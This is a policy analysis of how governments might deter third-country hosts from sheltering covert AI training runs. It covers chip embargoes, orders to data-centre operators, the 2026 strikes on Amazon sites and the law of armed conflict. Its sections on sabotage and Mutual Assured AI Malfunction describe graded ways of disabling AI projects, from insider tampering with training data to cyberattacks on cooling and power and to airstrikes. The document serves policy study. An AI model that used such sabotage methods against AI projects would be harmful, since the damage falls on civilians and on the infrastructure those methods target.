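A ban on chip sales would come too late to halt a computing run on chips the host already has. Cutting off spare parts and software support would take effect a little sooner, but still not soon enough. An embargo works best as a deterrent when the host has large plans. The United Arab Emirates intends to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus, and each gigawatt costs at least $50 billion including the chips, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. A chip embargo would put that project, which would cost at least $250 billion, at risk.

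Sanctions have a mixed record. They had no visible effect on Mullah Omar, and Scher and colleagues concede that they did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the UN lifted most of its sanctions on Iran after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in 2015, which shows that a punisher can exchange sanctions relief for compliance. Such bargains take years, so sanctions are better suited to punishing a host afterwards than to stopping a training run.

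### Orders to the companies that run data centres

A government can sometimes reach a foreign data centre through the company that operates it. International law lets a state regulate its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. The United States could therefore order an American operator in another country to keep records of what its customers compute, or to stop serving one of them.

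To find out how far this power might reach, Richardson and colleagues compiled a dataset of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. They searched country by country with an AI search tool, checked the results by hand and recorded who operated each project. The projects represent $360 billion of investment, which they use as a stand-in for computing capacity because few owners publish how many chips they have.

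| Operator's nationality | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Host country's own | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | About 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies account for three-quarters of the investment whose operator is known. The dataset attributes investment to American companies but not Chinese ones in 26 countries, and to Chinese companies but not American ones in 8. The figures probably understate China's share, since Chinese projects are poorly documented. They also stop in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects.

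The dataset covers only announced projects, so it offers little evidence about covert sites. A developer who wanted to hide would avoid Amazon and Microsoft and more likely use an operator that nobody had identified. Legal orders are therefore most useful when a customer misuses lawful, foreign-owned capacity, and in those cases they can be very precise. In October 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from cloud services it reportedly used in the Netherlands, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. The building and its other customers were unaffected.

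Such an order reduces B more than it increases L. The host loses the tenant's business but faces no further penalty, which makes the measure easy to justify when nobody knows what the government knew. However, the host also has jurisdiction over the building, so it could seize the site or forbid the operator to obey. Over time, a government that disliked the risk of such orders would choose local operators. President Trump's proposed ban on American companies building data centres abroad would speed up that change and leave Washington with less influence over foreign computing.

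### Sabotage

A data centre is easy to disable in principle. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that damage to the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. An attacker might do this through the site's computer network without hurting anyone. The usual precedent is Stuxnet, software that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. The United States and Israel were reportedly responsible.

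Sabotage is less useful for deterrence when it is secret. If a covert site's cooling fails and nobody claims responsibility, the project loses time, but other potential hosts learn nothing and the host government may blame the engineers. But claiming responsibility invites retaliation and shows defenders what to repair.

Sabotage may also get harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which considers mutual sabotage between great powers, argues that better surveillance and security could make AI projects resistant to covert attack, so a government that wanted to stop one would have to use missiles. It adds that better algorithms and training spread over many sites could eventually make large data centres unnecessary, leaving no good target for missiles. A small host would acquire such defences more slowly, though a wealthy tenant could bring its own.

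### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes this as the first documented case of a military deliberately attacking commercial data centres.

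Amazon divides each region into zones so that customers can keep operating if one fails. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the strikes impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain at the same time. Banking apps, food-delivery services and company systems stopped working. Fire caused part of the damage, and the water used to put it out caused more. In April, the loss of a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline.

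Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that Amazon admitted on 15 September that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones. Hindustan Times reports that more than 130 services in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted that month, and that Amazon had restored only five at each site. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site, and Iranian state media called it "destroyed".

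By then, most customers had restored their systems in other regions from backups. A developer with a copy of a forbidden model could do the same. The people who suffered most had kept their data in one place, and they probably also had the least reason to expect an attack.

Iran has since threatened host governments directly. In October the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments in the region not to give "finance, equity, land, and energy" to AI companies that help to attack Iran. He announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish governments that did, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). No other government seems to have come as close to threatening hosts with force over computing on their territory.

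The hosts have not yielded so far. EnterpriseAM found that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued, despite sporadic fighting and much higher insurance costs. The Emirates were considering spreading their planned campus across the country to make it harder to hit, and officials had suggested putting data centres underground. Private companies have been more hesitant. OpenAI had not signed its lease at the campus by September, and a consultant told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several developers had become more cautious about new projects in the region. Some business may move elsewhere. Two Egyptian companies have committed $400 million to data centres, and EnterpriseAM describes Egypt as hoping to take customers from the Gulf.

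The formula helps to explain why the governments held firm. Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the Emirates and was attacking Gulf states that hosted American military bases. Closing Amazon's buildings would not have made the Emirates much safer, so f was almost as high as h. Hosting also brought very large gains, including closer ties with Washington. Iran was fighting a war and had struck before it stated its demands, so the case is weak evidence about how a narrow threat would work in peacetime, but it shows that bombing data centres is not enough to make a host give them up.

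### How much time a strike would buy

Even very large attacks would delay a great power by only a few years, according to a simulation published in 2026. It projects how many chips the United States and China will have, removes some of them, and calculates how much later each country could train a superintelligent model. It assumes that software improves faster as computing grows.

Destroying between 50 and 90 per cent of the existing chips makes little difference in the simulation, because more new computing is added each year than the year before. Attacking the chip factories causes a delay almost ten times as long at its peak, but only if done early, before most of the chips needed are in place. An attack in the last year before superintelligence causes a delay of no more than three years in any scenario, even if the attacker keeps destroying new data centres as they open. The victim could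 also recover most of the lost time by giving nine-tenths of its surviving chips to its leading developer. The attacker would have to hit several dozen sites to achieve even this much delay.

These results assume that AI greatly speeds up its own development and that the victim spends whatever it takes to recover. They also concern countries with enormous computing reserves. A small host with one covert site would have no surviving chips to pool and no factories to make new ones. If suppliers had already cut it off, a single strike could end the project on its territory. But the developer could still rent chips in another country and resume from its last saved copy of the model. The delay would then depend more on how well other governments monitored their own data centres than on the strike itself.

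### The law on striking a data centre

The UN Charter lets a state use force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. A training run would not normally count as an armed attack, so neither self-defence nor the "unwilling or unable" doctrine would normally justify using force against one.

Once a war has begun, the law of armed conflict limits what each side may hit, regardless of who started it. According to the analysis in Just Security, a building is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. When in doubt, the attacker must presume that the building is civilian. Iranian state television said Iran had struck the Amazon sites to identify their role in supporting the enemy, but an attacker has to establish that role before it strikes.

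No public evidence shows that any army was using those sites. The US government generally requires its cloud contractors to keep military data in the United States or on American bases. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher quoted by Euronews (2026), thought the sites were very probably civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* is more cautious, because armed forces increasingly use the same public clouds as everyone else.

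A company training a forbidden model for commercial use contributes nothing to military action, so its data centre would ordinarily count as civilian. An attacker might argue that the host's army would use the model later, but future use can make a building a target only if the attacker is almost certain of it. The argument would be stronger for a project run by the host's armed forces, provided a war was already under way.

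Many data centres serve both civilian and military customers. A separate Just Security article discusses a simpler case of dual use, Russian warehouses that Ukraine attacked. If the warehouses supplied drone parts, as President Zelensky said, they were lawful targets despite their civilian trade.

The United States and Israel hold that a building shared by military and civilian users becomes a military objective as a whole, so an attacker need not count the destruction of civilian servers inside it as collateral damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count it, and must use a less destructive method, such as a cyber operation, if one would work. If a building housed both a covert training run and hospital records, the legality of a strike could depend on which view applied. Losing civilian servers can cause considerable harm even in peacetime. A fire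 at one French data centre in 2021 took down more than 3.6 million web pages (Opinio Juris, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, 2026).

### Protective actions in the draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would authorise force in some cases. Under its Article XII, any member may take "protective actions" when it has credible evidence that a state or private group is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to. These actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and destroying facilities. Members may take them against countries that never joined the agreement or have left it.

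Except in emergencies, a member must try measures such as trade restrictions, limits on assets, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council before using force. If the host is also a member, the agreement's council can also require extra monitoring or make it give up chips. A member that uses force must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. It may not seek territory, resources or regime change, and it must stop once the threat has ended.

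Those last conditions help deterrence because the host can see from them what it would save by giving in. Mullah Omar had little such assurance in October 2001. A host that surrendered its chips under Article XII could at least cite a published promise.

The safeguards have gaps. The member that acts also judges the evidence, and the council reviews the decision only afterwards. If the council needed consensus to condemn an action, as it does to approve an inspection, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The emergency exception could cover nearly every case, because a large site can pass the training limit within days. The draft's presumption that anyone exceeding its limits is aiming at superintelligence would also make force easier to justify.

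Article XII also relies on the Charter's right of self-defence and says this may require pre-emptive action. Members could agree not to treat a protective action as aggression, and the draft has them promise not to retaliate. A country outside the agreement has made no such promise, so it could treat the strike as an armed attack and respond with force, and it would have a good case under the Charter. The draft's instruction to limit civilian harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements" would do little to win over other governments, because the law of armed conflict forbids excessive harm to civilians whatever the mission requires.

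### Paying hosts to refuse

An accuser can also make refusal more attractive, most simply by helping with policing. In the example where k rises to $2 billion and the threat fails, a foreign contribution of $1 billion towards inspectors and record-keeping would make the threat work again. The accuser would have to increase the penalty by about $5.6 billion to have the same effect on the host's incentive.

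A larger reward could compensate for a threat that few people believe. If the accuser follows through only 10 per cent of the time, the threat provides $0.6 billion of the $3 billion needed. Suppose the accuser also offers the host a chip supply contract worth $7 billion. It would cancel the contract in 90 per cent of proven cases, because withholding a favour is easier than imposing a penalty. A host that shelters a site then has a 45 per cent chance of losing the contract. If an honest host has a 5 per cent chance of losing it by mistake, the contract adds $2.8 billion to the incentive. The total is then $3.4 billion, which is enough for the host to refuse the site.

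The payment has to depend on the host's continued good behaviour. A host that received the $7 billion in advance could keep it and shelter the site anyway. Annual payments would still require detection, because a host that nobody suspects would collect both the reward and rent for the site.

Governments already use access to computing in this way. In July 2026 the United States let the Emirati company G42, its cloud subsidiary and American companies in the Emirates obtain advanced chips without export licences, EnterpriseAM reports. Scher and colleagues' draft offers members access to computing, and they suggest adding security guarantees. They also cite a 1994 programme that helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. A similar fund could find lawful jobs for engineers whose covert employer had closed, so that they did not follow it to the next country.

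Rewards can encourage the behaviour they are meant to prevent. A government that had never considered hosting might let a suspicious warehouse open to be paid for closing it. Offering the same terms to every country that keeps an honest register would remove this temptation but would cost much more. Voters may also object to paying a foreign government for not hosting.

Chips are also an awkward reward because the more a host receives, the more inspectors have to watch and the more the supplier's own companies depend on the site. Brookings warns that host states could use this dependence as leverage over the United States in a later dispute, which would make Washington less likely to punish them. Remote access to supervised computers elsewhere avoids much of this, because the provider can end it within hours and has no buildings in the host country to lose. But many governments would find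 it a poor substitute for a data centre of their own.

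## Wording the threat and making it believed

After choosing a penalty, a government has to decide how much of its plan to publish. It could warn that it will hold hosts "fully accountable", as the Bush administration did over weapons of mass destruction, or it could state exactly how it will respond to each act.

### Vague and specific threats

A vague threat leaves officials free to treat each case differently. If the host turns out to be an ally, they can settle for a quiet protest without breaking a promise. A vague threat can also cover acts that nobody foresaw, and it is harder to evade than a precise one. A developer who knows that sites with more than 1,000 chips must register may build several with 999 each.

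*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives two examples of imprecise rules that seem to work. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. Judges also routinely apply words such as "reasonable". The first example is weak because perhaps no rival wanted to attack the grid. The second is better, but courts publish judgments that gradually clarify what "reasonable" means, and a host government would have no similar body of rulings to consult.

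A specific threat is easier to plan around and harder to abandon. Suppose that cutting off a friendly host's chips would cost the accuser $3 billion in trade and goodwill, while closing the site would bring it $2 billion in benefits. Without a public promise to act, the accuser would let the matter go. If it had made one, and breaking it would cost $2 billion in credibility, enforcing the threat would be cheaper than backing down. A host that understands this has more reason to believe the threat. But the accuser may then have to punish a country whose help it badly needs at the time.

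Knopf (2008), in *Wrestling with Deterrence*, criticises the Bush administration for relying too much on two extremes, vague threats and highly tailored ones. It threatened severe consequences against anyone who crossed the United States, while its planners worked on threats tailored to what each foreign leader valued. Jerrold Post, a psychologist whose work influenced the planners, pointed to Kim Jong Il's love of films and expensive French cognac. Knopf thought that threatening to overthrow Kim was more likely to work than threatening his supply of cognac.

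Knopf recommends a simple public message of the form "if any state does X, we will do Y". A short message that officials repeat often is less likely to cause misunderstanding than a set of subtle messages to individual states. It is also less insulting, because a government that complies can pretend the warning was meant for another state. That would help a minister who had promised voters digital independence.

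His main example is a threat that any "rogue state" using weapons of mass destruction or giving them to terrorists will face invasion, the removal of its government and the prosecution of its leaders. So "any state" meant any hostile state. Knopf reports that Bush officials told outside experts they would hesitate to strike Russia or Pakistan if terrorists obtained leaked nuclear material from either. A covert data centre could be in a friendly country, so a general threat over computing needs a penalty that the accuser would impose on a friend. Pausing chip licences might qualify, but an air strike would not.

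Knopf also stresses assurance, citing the economist Thomas Schelling's point that the threat "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other side also believes "And if you stop I won't". In Knopf's view, the Bush administration weakened its threats by talking about regime change, because some governments came to expect an attack whatever they did.

An accuser can keep some of the advantages of vagueness by telling the host which act it will punish and the minimum penalty, without saying what more it might do. Knopf's case for clear messages rests mainly on reasoning and on Cold War and Middle Eastern history. Nobody has tested how different wordings affect a government tempted to host.

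### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that rival powers deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rival powers would rather wreck a country's superintelligence project than wait for it to succeed. A country that alone had superintelligent AI might be able to dominate every other country, perhaps even by neutralising their nuclear weapons, and if it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Rivals could wreck the project fairly easily, because the largest data centres are visible and fragile. Putting one underground could take three to five times as long as an ordinary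 building project and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A government that understands this should expect its own project to fail, and so should not start one. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the United States and China are already in this position.

The threat has several levels. A state would start by spying on the project, then secretly degrade its training runs, for instance by having an insider tamper with the data. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these levels clear in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want data centres built far from cities.

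Their main example of an act that should trigger sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over all the research needed to design their successors. They illustrate it with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person.

MAIM is meant to deter states that want powerful AI, but a host may only want the rent. Hendrycks and colleagues think deterrence requires rational opponents, so for rogue regimes and extremist groups they rely mainly on denying them chips. An earlier proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, comes closer to a threat against hosts. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he wrote that countries in an agreement to halt advanced AI should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement broke its limits.

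### Seven conditions for deterrence

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and checks whether MAIM meets them between the United States and China. The results are rather different for a third-country host. The last column below assumes that the threat concerns unregistered chips and refused inspections.

| Condition | Between rival powers, according to MIRI | Against a third-country host |
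|---|---|---|
| Nobody can do the unwanted thing without crossing the line | Doubtful, since AI improves gradually and the proposed line comes very late | Mostly met, though small or very efficient runs could stay below the line |
| The threatening state can monitor the line | Doubtful, since even developers cannot predict what a model will be able to do | Partly met, since chips and large sites are easier to check than abilities |
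| It can explain the line clearly | Weak, since MAIM's line is loosely defined | Met, if the rule gives numbers and deadlines |
| It is able to carry out the threat | Doubtful, since sabotage would probably only cause delay | Good for withholding chips, poor for stopping a run in time |
| It is willing to carry out the threat | Doubtful for open attacks, which could escalate | Depends heavily on who the host is |
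| The threatened loss exceeds the gain | Doubtful, since the prize may be world dominance | Often met, unless the host will receive a powerful model |
| The other side responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain, since fear or ambition may lead to gambling | Often met, but less so if officials take bribes or the government lacks control |

MIRI considers the red line MAIM's biggest problem. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest the threat of sabotage would let a state demand inspections. But MIRI points out this is circular, because a state needs the inspections to know whether a rival has crossed the line that justifies sabotage. A state threatening hosts can avoid this circularity by treating refusal to admit inspectors as a breach in itself. The accuser still needs enough evidence to request an inspection, but doesn't need to know what the chips have computed.

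MIRI recommends drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A registration rule does roughly this. It lets outsiders check something they can count, but if it also limits lawful computing, it delays or gives up some of the benefits of AI.

A state may be unable to do enough damage through sabotage to stop a project. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises MIRI describes, in which players act out an AI race, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other, and both projects slowed but continued. MIRI admits the sample is small. A host with one site would find it harder to recover than a great power would, although the developer could still move elsewhere.

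The list has no separate condition for assurance. This omission matters less between two rivals who can each see what the other is building, but assurance should be an eighth condition for threats against hosts.

### The critics of MAIM and the reply

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks what made nuclear deterrence stable. Radar operators can see incoming missiles and tell who launched them, but a government could approach superintelligence in small steps without giving its rivals an obvious moment to act. The rivals might not see the project if it used hidden or widely scattered computers. Sabotage might also fail, and the victim could rebuild.

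They also doubt that governments would dare to carry out the threat. The United States said in its 2018 nuclear policy review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, especially while most governments regard training AI as normal and bombing data centres as outrageous.

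Hendrycks and Khoja quote another objection, from Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival sabotages it, so it gives up little by continuing.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that tried this would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that rivals would respond more severely each time it refused to negotiate. They add that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say most projections put months or years between the start of an intelligence recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also say that critics compare MAIM too closely with nuclear deterrence. A state that fears sabotage may hold back even if it could never prove who was responsible.

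The reply is convincing on the last point and on the general dangers of a race. It is weaker on whether sabotage would stop a determined great power, since protecting a project costs little compared with the prize Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The claim about months or years also depends on forecasts of something that has never happened.

Rehman's objection is even stronger for hosts. If a host loses only its tenant when it is discovered, it can collect rent until someone notices, then evict the tenant and apologize. The accuser has to threaten a further loss or require the host to hand over what it earned.

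### Why a host might expect to escape

A host is less likely to be punished if the accuser needs its help, as the United States needed Pakistan's after 2001, or if it invests heavily in the accuser's economy. Officials who announced a penalty with an enemy in mind will find reasons to postpone it when the host is such a partner. They may be right to postpone it if losing the alliance would do more harm than the site.

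A powerful friend can also protect the host. After the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad in November 2026, China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A host that lost American chips for sheltering a Chinese tenant might hope for Beijing's help. China has few advanced chips to spare, but it could offer loans, trade or diplomatic support.

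The timing of diplomatic visits can also affect enforcement. Just before President Trump travelled to China that month, reporters asked him about disagreements in his administration over how hard to press Beijing. According to Head Topics, he said that nobody would want to insult China right before arriving. He also suggested that American companies might be able to sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better chips existed. A host that had turned away Chinese tenants to please Washington could then find American companies selling the same chips directly to those tenants.

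The accuser may also be hiding AI computing of its own. With no international register in force, the United States and China have no duty to declare their AI computing to other countries, and both have military and intelligence agencies with reasons to keep some of it secret. A host accused of hiding 10,000 chips could ask how many its accuser is hiding. An accuser with secret sites also has a reason not to demand inspections, because the host might demand them in return.

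The accuser can best answer suspicion about its motives by registering its own sites first and accepting the inspections it wants others to accept. It could do this without revealing military secrets by declaring how many chips a classified site has and how much power they use, then letting inspectors check both figures without seeing the work. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day examine a site's code and report only whether it complies, though they call this speculative. A government that refuses even limited disclosure and inspection should expect other countries to treat its threat as a way to weaken competitors.

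### Whether American and Chinese backing would solve this

If the United States and China both supported the threat, a host could no longer play them against each other. It would have trouble finding another source of advanced chips, and other governments would be less likely to see the policy as an attempt to contain China.

A promise by each power not to protect a host from the other could deter the host more than a promise to punish it jointly, though, and it is easier to keep. Suppose each power has a 60 per cent chance of deciding to punish a given host, and the two decide independently. If they have agreed to act only together, the chance of punishment is 36 per cent. If either may act alone and the other has promised not to protect the host, it is 84 per cent. The figures are invented, and the two decisions would not really be independent.

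Joint backing would not remove the double standard, because the two countries with the most powerful AI industries would be policing everyone else. It might make the problem worse unless they accepted inspections too. Either could also run a secret project in a friendly country, and would then have to choose between protecting that country and keeping its promise to punish hosts.

The US-China AI dialogue has not yet reached any of these questions. In Manhattan on 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. Those controls are the main penalty Washington could use against a host.

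Trump and Xi finished their Washington summit later that week without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but their governments did announce the Super Intelligence Dialogue and its incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans call the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese call it AI. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

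By mid-November, few details about the channel were public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A channel like this could carry a warning about a suspicious site in a third country, but neither government has publicly said it would use the channel for that.

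The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added only an unwritten understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. Bessent said it would not affect the two countries' competition over AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump also told Fox News both leaders wanted regulations, but he gave no terms that would bind either country.

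By late November 2026 the dialogue had publicly produced an alert channel with unclear rules and a spoken understanding about weapons. Nothing in the public record covers limits on training, a chip register or third-country hosts, so a host government has no reason yet to expect the United States and China to act together against it. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

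### A poor declaration and a better one

A government that copied the language of the Bush years might write:

> We will hold any country that harbours dangerous AI computing fully accountable. All options remain on the table.

"Any country" commits the accuser to equal treatment that it may not intend to give. "Harbours" could cover a government that runs a site as well as one that never noticed it, and "dangerous" lets the accuser decide afterwards what the offence was. "Fully accountable" and "all options" name no penalty. The statement also does not mention evidence, give the host time to respond or offer to spare a host that cooperates.

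The version below is longer and sounds less fierce. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Clause | Wording | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Act | "This policy applies to any state that, after we warn it, leaves a site with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents unregistered or refuses to admit inspectors. We count linked sites as one." | Tells the host what to avoid and makes it harder to split a site into small parts |
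| Evidence | "We will send a warning only if two independent kinds of evidence point to the site. We will show at least one to the host and to three neutral governments." | Lowers the risk of a false accusation while protecting some secret sources |
| Time to answer | "The host has 24 hours to reply and disconnect the site from outside networks, and three days to admit inspectors. If it cannot reach the site, it can meet both deadlines by asking for help." | Gives both sides dates they can check and protects a weak government that acts honestly |
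| Graded penalty | "If the host misses a deadline, we will stop issuing licences for AI chips to that country the next day. After 30 days we will also end servicing and bar the responsible officials from entering our territory. If the government runs the site itself, we may go further." | Starts with something the accuser can do to a friend and leaves the upper limit open |
| Assurance | "We will not punish a state that reports a site or meets these deadlines, even if training has finished. We will lift all penalties within 14 days of inspectors confirming that the site has closed or registered. We will register our own sites and accept the same inspections." | Gives the host a reason to cooperate and answers the charge of double standards |

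This declaration depends less on proving what officials privately knew, because the penalty follows from what they did after the warning.

The policy also has two weaknesses. As under the draft treaty, a large site could finish its run and send the model abroad before the deadlines pass, so the policy would do more to discourage a host from accepting the tenant than to interrupt a run. A host might also repeatedly shelter sites, collect the rent, and report each one only after training had finished. The accuser could prevent this by limiting immunity to a government's first late report from the same operator, or by making the host give up its earnings.

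Before publishing such a declaration, officials should go through the countries most likely to host a site and ask whether they would stop chip licences for each one. If they wouldn't do so for an important ally, they should choose a milder first penalty that they would apply to every country, because that is more useful than a harsher one with exceptions everybody can guess.

### Signs that a policy is failing

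A year without discovered sites reveals little, so officials need to watch for other changes:

- Hosts stop sharing customs or electricity records, or take longer to answer warnings. They may fear that honest information will lead to punishment, though an unrelated quarrel could have the same effect.
- Governments stop reporting sites themselves while the number of missing chips keeps growing.
- The accuser confirms a breach and does nothing, or changes its definition of a breach to spare a friend.
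- Countries that have complied remain under penalties. Others will then see no advantage in complying.
- Hosts replace foreign operators with local ones, or bury and scatter their data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a refusal to negotiate combined with such protection as a sign of hostile intent, but a host may simply fear a neighbour's missiles, as the United Arab Emirates does.
- Inspectors keep finding lawful sites. The evidence standard is probably too low, and hosts will become less willing to let them in.

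An unpunished breach can quickly make a threat less credible. Suppose a host thinks the accuser is equally likely to be resolute, punishing 80 per cent of proven breaches, or bluffing, punishing only 10 per cent. The host then expects a 45 per cent chance of punishment for a proven breach. That falls to 23 per cent after the accuser ignores one proven breach, and to 13 per cent after it ignores two. In the earlier example of a host weighing its gains against a $20 billion penalty, the threat stopped working when the chance of punishment fell below 34 per cent, so ignoring one breach would be enough to make it fail.

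If the accuser had punished that first breach instead, the host's expectation would have risen to 72 per cent. The first proven case therefore matters more than any later one, and an accuser that is not ready to enforce its policy would do better to delay announcing it.
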